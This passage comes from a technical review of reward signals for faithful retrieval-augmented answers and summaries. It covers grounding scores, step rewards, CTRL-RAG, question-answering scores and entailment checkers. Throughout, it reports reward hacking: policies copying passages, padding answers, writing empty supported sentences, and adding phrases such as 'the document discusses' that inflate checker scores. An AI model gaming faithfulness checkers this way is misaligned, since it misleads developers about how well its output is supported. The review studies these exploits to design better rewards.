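They left out think–search because the agents already did well on it. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on 24,000 judgements by Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided the information–think score. The model agreed with one author on 91 of 100 examples. The think–answer score only checks whether the answer's text appears in the preceding reasoning, so an agent can satisfy it by writing an unsupported name in its reasoning and then giving that name as the answer.

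Because the weights are small, the reward still depends mostly on matching the answer key. A correct answer with no grounding earns 1.0, while a wrong one with perfect grounding earns 0.07. Larger weights reduced accuracy. Timing also mattered, so the agent trained on exact match alone for the first pass through the data, and the two extra terms were then phased in over half a pass. The next table gives averages over seven benchmarks. Its last two rows use the information–think term without the think–answer term.

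| Training | Exact match | Information–think |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| Both extra terms, phased in | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Information–think, phased in | 0.447 | 0.697 |
| Information–think from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the last row as reward hacking, because the agent concentrated on the faithfulness score to the detriment of accuracy. But that agent was as accurate as the one trained on exact match alone and scored much higher for faithfulness, so a developer who cares most about support might prefer it. The table doesn't show whether its answers were better supported, because the model that produced the information–think scores also supplied the information–think reward and so isn't a held-out evaluator. The gain in exact match doesn't depend on that model, but exact match doesn't measure support.

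Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found a similar problem in small reasoning models that are given a passage instead of searching for one. On questions about news articles, a judge accepted 67.4% of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers as faithful, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were free of unsupported sentences. Many of these sentences had little to do with the answer, but even counting only the steps that mattered to it, just 39.1% of the chains were free of unsupported sentences.

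To test whether faulty reasoning does harm when the answer is right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported steps. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors.

They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The DeepSeek model's reasoning became less faithful as training went on, even though more of its answers were faithful. Rewarding a correct answer makes every sentence before it more likely, including the unsupported ones. The paper says GRPO reduces hallucinations in final answers, but its averages over five datasets show a reduction for only one of three models.

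| Model | Training | Faithful answers, % | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | None | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| | Correct answers only | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| | Step rewards | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 81.3 | 60.2 |
| | Correct answers only | 80.0 | 63.7 |
| | Step rewards | 83.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| | Correct answers only | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| | Step rewards | 91.5 | 73.7 |

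Qwen3-1.7B is the clearest case in this literature where rewarding matches to the answer key reduced faithfulness. After training, its answers matched the key slightly better, but the share supported by the passage fell by more than eight percentage points.

The "step rewards" rows show the paper's remedy. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence of the reasoning gets −1. If it is right, the checker HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence with the passage and gives +1 if it is supported and −1 if it is not. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the method also cuts the reasoning there and has the model write a new continuation from the supported part, so that GRPO can compare the two continuations.

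The models learned to exploit the checker by writing sentences that were supported but added nothing, so Nie and colleagues penalised redundancy. For each supported sentence, the program finds the most similar earlier sentence in the reasoning. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, it subtracts 0.2 from that sentence's reward, then 0.4 for the next sentence that repeats the same point, and so on, until the fifth earns nothing. A second penalty discourages repeated phrases.

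On the DeepSeek model, removing the redundancy penalty lowered faithful answers from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing the repeated-phrase penalty lowered them to 74.1%, and removing the second continuations lowered them to 67.2%, barely above the untrained model. Much of the improvement in answers therefore came from comparing continuations, and the checker's reward for each sentence added little without that comparison. As measured by a separate judge, Qwen3-32B, unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers to the news questions fell from 21.0% to 7.5%.

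The redundancy penalty applies only to sentences that resemble the model's earlier ones, so a true but irrelevant sentence that appears once still gets its full +1.

### Removing the evidence on purpose

In *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) deal with irrelevant steps by counting a step as faithful only if it relies on documents that the question needs. (Their method, FaithRL, is different from Nie and colleagues' method of the same name.) They also train on unanswerable questions like the shortened Harrow Bridge example. For two of their three datasets, they created these questions by removing one necessary document and changing the reference answer to "I don't know". The third dataset already contained some.

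Their reward depends on how the model performed before training. If it answered a share x₀ of questions correctly and a share y₀ wrongly, then

- a correct answer, or a justified refusal, earns +y₀,
- an unnecessary refusal earns 0, and
- an error earns −x₀.

Let p be the probability that a guess is correct, and let x₀ and y₀ be the model's initial rates of correct and wrong answers. On an answerable question, guessing beats refusing when p × y₀ > (1 − p) × x₀, so p must exceed x₀ / (x₀ + y₀). On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B started with 54.1% correct and 32.8% wrong, which would put the threshold at 62%. Qwen2.5-7B started with 59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong, which would put it at 78%. A model that makes few errors to begin with therefore needs a higher probability of being correct before guessing is better than refusing.

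A verifier then checks each step. When an answer has a positive advantage, the update reinforces only its faithful steps, and when the advantage is negative, it penalises only the unfaithful ones. A sound first step no longer suffers because a later step went wrong. These are the averages over the three datasets, in per cent, with justified refusals counted as correct:

| Training | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong | Qwen, correct | Qwen, wrong |
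|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 30.4 | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 80.7 | 16.1 | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 | 13.1 | 82.2 | 9.3 |
| Gui and colleagues | 84.3 | 9.8 | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Even plain GRPO nearly halved Llama's errors, probably because the key now lists "I don't know" as the correct answer when the evidence is missing. Matching the key and following the evidence then require the same reply. But this training doesn't always work. When Zhang and colleagues made 30% of their training questions unanswerable, one search agent refused 52.2% of test questions, while another, which had first learned from a stronger model's examples, refused only 1.8%.

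The effect on reasoning was larger. During training, the share of Qwen's reasoning steps that the evidence supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO and TruthRL produced no meaningful improvement. The method rewards something very close to this measure, so some rise was to be expected. It requires a dataset that lists the documents each question needs. Researchers have such lists for public benchmarks, but a company with its own document collection would have to make one.

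### Rewarding what the documents change

Tan and colleagues take a different approach in CTRL-RAG and measure how much the evidence affects the policy's own probabilities. For each answer y to a question q, they compute its likelihood with all the retrieved documents D. They then remove each supporting document d in turn and find the removal that lowers the likelihood most:

E(y) = log P(y | q, D) − min over d of log P(y | q, D without d)

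The reward for an answer of T tokens is

R = E(y) / √T if E(y) > 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the full Harrow Bridge passage is one of several documents, and the policy gives the answer "Ada Lindqvist" a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.01 without it. E is log 90, or 4.5. If the answer takes four tokens, the reward is 2.25. But if the policy has memorised the designer's name and gives it a probability of 0.6 without the passage, E is only 0.41 and the reward is zero. The passage supports the answer equally well in both cases. CTRL-RAG therefore rewards reliance on the documents, which is closer to the causal sense of "faithful" than to whether the documents support the answer.

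A sentence that is partly wrong can also earn a high reward. The full passage makes "designed by Ada Lindqvist" far more likely, which could easily outweigh the effect of a wrong opening year in the same sentence. Tan and colleagues' preferred version guards against errors by rescaling R to between 0 and 1 within each group of answers, then multiplying it by 1 if the answer contains the reference text and by 0 if it doesn't. The reward therefore depends on the answer key again, because an answer must match it before its use of the documents counts.

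They trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on seven benchmarks. One of these, PRGB, uses placeholders to stop models from relying on memorised facts. The scores below are accuracies for the versions that reason before answering.

| Training | 8B, average | 8B, PRGB | 30B, average | 30B, PRGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
| Plus correctness reward | 83.6 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
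| Plus document reward | 83.8 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| Plus both, multiplied | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

The document reward did well without any answer key, especially on PRGB. The paper reports that it led by more than three points there in every comparison, but the table shows a lead of 1.4 points over the correctness reward for the 8B model, and the two rewards tied at 76.6 without reasoning.

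Training is also sensitive to length normalisation and the KL penalty. Without the division by √T, the policy repeated itself until it reached the length limit, because each extra token could add to E. Dividing by T instead kept the answers from growing but impeded learning. With a KL penalty, training collapsed within 20 steps at every weight tried from 0.01 to 0.05, so the researchers removed the penalty. The method also requires extra passes through the policy to compute the likelihoods for each answer, and someone has to label the supporting documents in advance.

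Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward can penalise a model for using its memory to correct a mistaken document. A larger gap in the evidence is that all seven benchmarks measure accuracy, and none checks each claim in an answer against the documents.

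## Question-answering scores: asking the answer and the evidence the same questions

Question-answering scores compare an answer with the retrieved passages and need no reference answer, unlike exact match and token F1, which compare it only with a stored key. The assumption is that a question about a faithful answer's content should get the same reply from the answer as from the passages. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) turned this idea into QAGS, a score for news summaries. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) introduced a similar score.

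QAGS has four steps:

1. A program picks out the names and noun phrases in the text it is scoring.
2. A question-writing model writes questions to which those phrases are the replies.
3. A question-answering model replies to each question twice, once from the text and once from the evidence.
4. Token F1 compares the two replies, and the score is the average over all n questions:

score = (1/n) × sum of F1(reply from the evidence, reply from the text)

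Here are some questions that the Harrow Bridge answers might produce.

| Candidate | Question | Reply from candidate | Reply from passage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the wrong year | When did the Harrow Bridge open? | 1913 | 4 May 1931 | 0 |
| B | Who designed it? | Ada Lindqvist | Ada Lindqvist | 1 |
| A, the paraphrase | When did the crossing carry its first traffic? | 1931 | 4 May 1931 | 0.5 |
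| A | Who drew up the plans? | Ada Lindqvist | Ada Lindqvist | 1 |
| D, the empty sentence | What was opened? | The Harrow Bridge | The Harrow Bridge | 1 |

The false answer, B, now averages 0.5, below the true answer, A, at 0.75, and the first question shows where the error is. But C, the copied passage, scores 1 because its replies match word for word, and D also scores 1. If GRPO sampled these four answers, the advantages would be +0.90 for C and D, −0.30 for A and −1.51 for B. Training would discourage the false answer, but it would also favour copying and empty answers over a good paraphrase.

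### Support and coverage

In step 3, FEQA replaces one of the replies with the phrase that the question was written about. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021), a score for chatbots that answer from a given text, changes step 4 by comparing the replies with an entailment model, so "LA" can match "Los Angeles". A pair of replies gets 1 if the reply from the evidence entails the other, and 0 if it contradicts the other or if there is no reply from the evidence. Other pairs get their token F1 score. "4 May 1931" entails "1931", so A should now score 1, while B stays at 0.5.

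All three scores draw their questions from the output, so they test support. Questions drawn from the evidence test coverage, meaning how much of the evidence the output includes. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, combined the two. Their precision is the QAGS average, and their recall is

recall = sum of w × (1 − probability of "no answer" from the output) / sum of w

over questions drawn from the source. The weight w is a model's estimate of how important each question is, learned from which questions human-written summaries answer. The final score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

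This recall rewards an output for answering a question, even if the answer is wrong. B would get full credit for "When did the Harrow Bridge open?" because it gives a year. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but accepted it because token F1 would give "ACL" no credit for matching "Association for Computational Linguistics".

On news summaries rated by experts, precision alone correlated at 0.47 with ratings of consistency with the source and at 0.22 with ratings of relevance. Recall alone correlated at 0.31 and 0.38, and the combined score at 0.42 and 0.39. Adding recall therefore made the score a slightly worse measure of faithfulness. For this reason, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) left questions from the source out of *QAFactEval*.

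Coverage of the source is also the wrong target for RAG. A question generator could produce "How much did the bridge cost?" from the Harrow Bridge passage, but the user didn't ask that. QuestEval weights questions based on the document and what summaries usually include, not on what a particular user wants to know.

### Agreement with people

The early results were good for their time. On 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between QAGS and human judgements of consistency, against 0.30 for the best other score they tried, a version of BLEU. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that copy less from the article, the correlation was only 0.17, against 0.13 for the best alternative. FEQA reached 0.32 on CNN and Daily Mail and 0.26 on XSum, but Durmus and colleagues had excluded copied sentences, so these figures aren't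 comparable with those for QAGS.

Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on chatbot responses, half of them consistent with their source. Q² classified 77.3% of the responses correctly, compared with 65.3% for an entailment model applied to the whole response. Other papers had found that entailment models did better. Fabbri and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the choice of components, especially the model that writes the questions and the one that decides whether a question has an answer. Their best combination improved on earlier question-answering scores by 14% on average and beat the best entailment score they tested.

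*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 scores on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims. It measured how often each score ranks a consistent text above an inconsistent one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. It computed every score by comparing the text with its source, even BERTScore and word overlap, which normally use a reference text.

| Score | Average over nine datasets |
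|---|---|
| Entailment model (ANLI) | 81.5 |
| Entailment, sentence by sentence (SummaC) | 81.4 |
| Q², rebuilt with larger models | 80.7 |
| QuestEval | 71.4 |
| BERTScore | 71.4 |
| Word overlap (token F1) | 63.8 |
| Average of the top three | 86.0 |

Q² and the entailment models scored nearly the same overall, but they did well on different material. The ANLI model scored higher on one set of XSum summaries (83.8 to 70.9), while Q² scored higher on one dialogue set (86.1 to 77.7). This explains why averaging their scores helped.

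These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both the checkers and the texts they judge have changed since 2022. We can't infer much from the near-tie about how Q² would compare with a checker from 2026. Some researchers still use the older scores for evaluation. For example, *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarisation system for languages with few resources, uses QAGS and QuestEval.

### Training on the answers to questions

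The main training experiment predates all of these scores. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) trained a summariser on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They made questions by hiding names in the article's sentences, then had a BERT model fill the gaps using the summary. One score was the token F1 of the model's answers, and the other, which they called confidence, was the probability it gave to the correct answer. Both scores measure how much of the article the summary covers.

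They combined these scores with ROUGE-L in two ways. One reward gave the three components equal weights. The other used weights fitted to the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected:

reward = 0.86 × ROUGE-L + 2.27 × confidence + 0.64 × question F1

All versions kept some next-word training on reference summaries. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles. In the last two rows of the table, half of the training articles had no reference summary, so their reward could come only from the question scores.

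| Training | ROUGE-L | Question F1 | Confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combined, equal weights | 38.33 | 16.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Combined, fitted weights | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted, plus validation articles | 38.23 | 16.16 | 41.75 | 6.40 | 6.75 |
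| Fitted, plus test articles | 37.96 | 16.17 | 42.14 | 6.89 | 6.80 |

Training with ROUGE-L as the reward raised ROUGE-L by four points but lowered both question-answering scores, and the summaries tended to start sensibly and then turn into nonsense. Both combined rewards raised all three of their component scores, though by much smaller amounts. People found the resulting summaries more relevant, but not more readable, than those from the model without reward training.

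The comparison probably exaggerates the combined rewards' advantage over ROUGE-L. The combined rewards shared the training equally with next-word prediction, while the ROUGE-L run appears to have used Paulus and colleagues' setting, which gave next-word prediction a weight of only 0.0016. That difference may explain some of the collapse in readability. Also, no run used the question scores without ROUGE-L.

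The larger limitation for this report is that nobody rated the summaries for faithfulness. The questions came from the article, so a summary could add an invented claim without lowering its reward, as long as the blanks in the questions could still be filled. The experiment shows that a coverage reward can make summaries more relevant, but not that it makes them more faithful.

*Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019) had used a similar reward for a system that only selects words from the article. The reward also included terms for fluency, length and overlap with a reference.

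Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, brought the idea to GRPO. They collected about 30,000 facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write passages and questions around them, which gave 10,000 question-answer pairs for training. For some pairs they swapped in a false fact, so that a model answering from memory would be wrong. The policy writes its reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. Its reward is the sum of three terms, each 0 or 1:

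- whether the short answer exactly matches the key,
- whether a language model that sees the long answer in place of the passage can give the correct short answer, and
- whether the output has the right format.

The second term is a question-answering score with a single question. D scores zero because nobody can work out from it when the bridge opened. This term is therefore one of the few rewards so far that penalise empty answers, but it tests only the answer to that one question. "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and was the longest in Europe" would get full marks for the year, with no penalty for the invented record. Si and colleagues report a 22.6% improvement in the overall score of Llama-3-8B across 11 tasks, including summarisation and long answers from retrieved passages.

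Two other recent systems use coverage rewards, rewarding a summary for what a second model can recover from it. *SUMONE* (2026) compresses an agent's history, hides parts of that history, and scores how well a fixed model rebuilds them from the summary. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) rewards summaries of a student's work for how well a model can use them to predict the student's other responses.

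Rewards for support have mostly not used question answering. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) used an entailment model, and Nie and colleagues and Pham and colleagues used checkers in 2026. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026), which trains a dialogue summariser to be faithful, combines ROUGE, BERTScore, length and a reward model that applies written principles.

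One likely reason is the amount of computation. QAGS generates 100 candidate questions for each summary, keeps 20 and answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from its source, which makes 40 replies. At R1-Zero's rate of 512 answers per training step, that would be 20,480 replies per step, plus the question generation. Asking only five questions would cut the replies by three quarters, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it lowered the correlation with human judgements from 0.55 to 0.42. *Just ClozE!* (2022) describes a faster score, QUALS, that generates questions and replies together.

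### Openings for a trained policy

Copying is the only exploit that researchers have seen in training with a closely related reward. In early experiments, Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers that matched the key. The models began to copy spans from the passage and lost the ability to write long answers, so the researchers added the second term. Wang and colleagues had predicted copying for QAGS itself, since questions get the same answers from a copied text as from its source. Pham and colleagues observed both copying and very short answers, but they used a checker as the reward.

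The other weaknesses below come from tests on finished texts. That a policy would learn to exploit them is a prediction.

**Padding** an answer with correct details can raise its score without fixing its errors, because the score is an average over questions. If B added "It cost 2.1 million crowns", a third question would get a matching reply and B's score would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, even though the year would still be wrong. *TRUE* describes a real case in which a summary claimed that police had questioned a French politician's wife over working illegally, when the article mentioned payment for fake work. Q² gave the summary a high score because most of the questions got matching replies. Using the lowest question score instead of the average would expose such errors, but it would also reject more good answers when the question writer or answerer made a mistake. Padding can also raise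 coverage rewards, because a longer summary can answer more questions. *SUMONE* subtracts a length penalty to prevent this.

**Few or easy questions.** If Q² can't produce a valid question from an output, it uses an entailment model instead, which gives 0.5 when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the text. Q² needed this fallback for 6% to 8% of the labelled responses and about 20% of randomly chosen ones, many of them small talk. The refusal E would probably get 0.5 from the fallback, the same score as B, and D gets a full score from one easy question. If stating facts risks a lower score, a policy could therefore learn to state fewer of them.

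Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* that about 26% of the unsupported words in the summaries they studied were outside names and noun phrases, so no question asked for them directly. A score can still catch such words when they appear in a question about something else. When a chatbot called coffee "very acidic" and its source called it "slightly acidic", Q² generated the question "What is very acidic?", found no answer in the source and correctly gave a score of 0.

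This can also lead to the wrong words being marked as unsupported. B might produce the question "What opened in 1913?" If the question-answering model finds no answer in the passage, "The Harrow Bridge" is marked as unsupported, though the name is correct. If the model carelessly answers "The Harrow Bridge" anyway, B gets credit. In one set of faulty XSum summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained invented material from the summary. Having people write the questions didn't solve the problem, and checking whether each word occurred in the source located errors better. Kamoi and colleagues found that the scores were still often accurate for whole summaries, so the fault matters most to developers who want to reward or penalise individual claims.

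**Word overlap.** Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that token F1 penalised correct replies 16% of the time because the wording differed. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in 8% of cases in a similar check of 400. A policy trained on such a score is rewarded for using the evidence's exact phrases, as C does with its date. Comparing replies by entailment, as Q² does, should weaken this incentive.

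The question writer and the answerer both make mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that the answerer got 32.5% of questions wrong when it read the article. Yet a stronger answerer didn't improve QAGS. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the weakest of three answerers gave a correlation of 0.55 and the strongest gave 0.51, so many of these errors may behave like random noise on finished summaries. Such noise by itself only slows training. But if the errors depend on wording, a policy can exploit them by learning which phrasings lead to questions that the answerer gets right.

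A policy has this influence because the questions come from its own output, so fixing the questions in advance removes it. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which trains image generators with GRPO, uses a checklist of questions tied to each prompt, and Si and colleagues also fix their question before the policy writes anything. But fixed questions can't cover claims that nobody expected, so they miss the unsupported additions that QAGS and FEQA were built to find.

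## Entailment and claim checking: scores that read the evidence

Entailment scores compare an answer with the evidence directly, without using generated questions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In a RAG system, an entailment model estimates the probability that the retrieved passages entail the answer.

### From passages to a reward

A typical checker turns the passages and the answer into a reward in five steps:

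1. A program splits the answer into sentences or shorter claims.
2. It splits the evidence into chunks, which can be single sentences or whole documents.
3. The entailment model gives every pair of chunk d and claim c a probability g(d, c) that the chunk supports the claim.
4. Each claim keeps its highest probability over all the chunks.
5. The claim counts as supported if that probability reaches a threshold κ, often 0.5.

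The reward, as before, is the share of claims that pass.

Chunk size matters because taking the maximum score across chunks can't combine their evidence. Suppose a program splits the Harrow Bridge passage into its two sentences. One gives the opening date and the other names the designer, so neither supports all of answer A, which fails despite being a good paraphrase. The copied passage C still passes because each of its sentences matches a chunk exactly. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a widely used family of checkers, avoids this problem by using whole documents as chunks, but it still assumes that a single document is enough to support each sentence.

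Longer chunks can also make the scores less accurate, because entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization*, measured how often RoBERTa scored a faithful summary sentence above an unfaithful one. It did so 89.8% of the time when given only the relevant source sentence and 78.6% when given the whole article. Scoring against each sentence of the article and taking the maximum gave 85.0%. The choice of model mattered even more. BART had nearly the same accuracy as RoBERTa on a standard entailment test (89.9% against 90.2%), but ranked the faithful sentence higher only 71.9% of the time when given the relevant source sentence.

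If the checker reads the whole Harrow Bridge passage and makes no mistakes, the five candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | Scored by sentence | Scored by claim |
|---|---|---|
| A, the faithful paraphrase | 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| B, the wrong year | 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| C, the copied passage | 2/2 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| D, "was opened and had a designer" | 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| E, the refusal | 0, or left out | 0/0, undefined |

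As with the question-answering scores, the false answer (B) scores below the paraphrase (A), but C and D get full marks. Splitting answers into claims gives B partial credit for naming the right designer. If A, B, C and D form a GRPO group, this credit has no effect, because rescaling gives B the same advantage with or without it. Partial credit affects training only when a group includes false answers with different amounts of error.

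Checking claims also takes a lot of computation. FActScore, which scores text that a model wrote without retrieval, splits the text into "atomic facts" and looks for support in documents retrieved afterwards. *MiniCheck* reports that biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 such facts, and that comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. Training with 512 answers per step, as R1-Zero did, would then require between 66,000 and 105,000 checks per step. *MiniCheck* found that its models reached high accuracy on whole sentences without this splitting.

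### The checkers and how they learned

The older tools reuse entailment models. SummaC compares blocks of the source with blocks of the summary and combines the scores into one number. AlignScore fine-tunes RoBERTa on a mixture of tasks, splits long texts and combines the scores of the pieces. *GSAR* (2026) describes Vectara's HHEM as a fine-tuned classifier that labels a text as hallucinated or not. RAGAS has a large language model split an answer into statements and judge which ones the retrieved passages support.

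*MiniCheck* generates its own training data because real errors with human labels are scarce. In one of its methods, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only together, then writes a document containing all these sentences. To support "Ada Lindqvist designed the Harrow Bridge", for example, a document might state that the bridge and the town's railway station had the same designer, and that Lindqvist designed the station. GPT-4 then rewrites the document without one of the two sentences, so that it no longer supports the claim. The training data therefore includes nearly identical documents with opposite labels, and the checker has to learn which details matter.

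The other method starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarises each part, and a program removes sentences from that part one at a time to check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, an entailment dataset. The best model trained on this mixture has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. Pham and colleagues used a later version as their reward, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on data written by Llama-3.1-405B.

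### How often checkers are wrong

The main test of claim checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims, source documents and human labels. Its metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. One of the datasets is RAGTruth, a set of answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data that GPT-4, Llama-2 and similar models wrote from given sources. According to *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), human annotators marked the passages in these texts that conflict with the source or have no basis in it.

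In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compare their own system, which combines the verdicts of three models, with the November 2026 leaderboard. Their company sells the system. The Qwen3-32B figures come from *HalluGuard* (2025).

| Checker | Average of 11 | RAGTruth | News summaries (CNN) | Experts' questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 87.8 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 90.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
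| Clef | 79.0 | 87.3 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6 | 85.9 | 69.1 | 60.2 |

Progress has been slow. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives a score of 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, only two points below the best systems of late 2026. That gap is about as wide as Hobbs and Hinson's 95% confidence interval.

The CNN column shows how easily checkers miss a single wrong detail in a long summary. One of the three models in GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson call Reader A, caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries when used alone, while GauntletScore caught 33. The errors Reader A missed but GauntletScore caught were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, and names that the article never mentions. More than half of GauntletScore's 15 additional correct verdicts depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. This supports scoring an answer in parts, at least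 down to the sentence.

Balanced accuracy also determines how strongly a reward responds to real errors. Let u be the share of a policy's claims that are unsupported, k the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and c the share of unsupported claims that it catches. If the checker's mistakes don't depend on how the policy words its claims, the expected reward is

R = (1 − u) × k + u × (1 − c) = k − u × (k + c − 1)

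The factor k + c − 1 equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 90%, replacing an unsupported claim with a supported one earns 0.8 times the credit a perfect checker would give. At 60%, the level of the ExpertQA results, it earns only 0.2 times that credit.

On RAGTruth, 7.8% of the claims are unsupported. Reader A accepts 92.7% of the supported claims and catches 78.9% of the unsupported ones, so the expected reward is 0.87. About 2% of the claims it accepts are unsupported, but 52% of the claims it rejects are supported, because supported claims are so much more common. A policy that made no errors would get a reward of only 0.93. To score higher, it would have to word its true claims in ways that Reader A accepts more readily.

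In Pham and colleagues' run, the reward rose from 87% to 99%. This ceiling doesn't apply exactly to that run, which used a different checker and different questions. But such a large rise suggests that something besides the number of errors changed, and their policy had started copying.

False alarms also make published hallucination rates harder to interpret. Hobbs and Hinson report that on Vectara's leaderboard in October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from 2025, had 5.6%. A checker that wrongly rejected one good summary in 20 would give even a perfect model a rate of 5%.

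### Shared words and empty phrases

A checker's mistakes depend on wording. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed in 2019 that entailment models tend to accept a second text that reuses the words of the first. Such a model may treat "The designer thanked the engineer" as entailing "The engineer thanked the designer", because every word matches. Newer checkers do better, but they still have trouble with paraphrases. On AggreFact-XSum, whose summaries paraphrase heavily, GauntletScore accepts only 65% of supported claims, compared with 95% on the CNN summaries. AI agents reviewed a sample of its errors on claims from Wikipedia and found that it had rejected some fair paraphrases. Answer A is at more risk from such a checker than answer C.

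In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested how much checkers depend on such surface cues. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels using only features like word overlap. They called an example easy if this classifier was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six scores they tested did worse on the hard examples. SummaC and QuestEval declined the most, while MiniCheck declined less.

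They also compared how scores changed when people minimally corrected unfaithful summaries and when GPT-4 paraphrased or simplified summaries without changing the facts. GPT-4 may occasionally have introduced an error. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and stay the same after harmless rewording, but SummaC, AlignScore and a similar score called UniEval were overly sensitive to rewording. SummaC's score did not rise after corrections. MiniCheck's score often fell when a sentence used a negation to express the same meaning. Adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary often raised the score as much as correcting the error did.

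In their last test, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that raise scores without adding facts. They took the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for each score and searched for word pairs that were unusually common in them. This led them to the fragment "the document discusses", and they also tried a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document. Adding such phrases to the end of a summary raised its SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. The gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries from weak and strong language models.

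In one hand-picked example, AlignScore rated a claim about the UK release date of the PlayStation 4 at 0.33, and at 0.76 with the assertion added. In another, MiniCheck rated the claim that water has "structural memory" at 0.005, and at 0.49 with "The document discusses" added. The second claim would still narrowly fail a threshold of 0.5, so a threshold offers some protection. But a policy generates far more wordings during training than two researchers can test, and each one that passes becomes more likely. Checking each sentence separately would keep such a phrase from helping a false claim next to it pass, but a phrase that passes on its own would still raise the average score.

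These tricks worked less well on a prompted GPT-4o mini than on the specialised checkers, although GPT-4o mini sometimes used information from its training instead of the source. The study predates the checkers at the top of the 2026 leaderboard, and nobody has reported whether the same phrases work on them.

### Training summarisers on entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues, in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), trained a summariser with 11 billion parameters on XSum, where each reference summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article and the source is the rest. The reward used an equally large entailment model from *TRUE*, and combined two terms:

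reward = (1 − α) × log P(the article entails the summary) + α × log [π₀(summary) / π(summary)]

The second term is a KL penalty, with the supervised model as π₀. The logarithm in the first term penalises confident rejections heavily. A probability of 0.9 gives −0.1, while 0.01 gives −4.6. The reward needs no reference summaries, so a developer can use it on articles that nobody has summarised.

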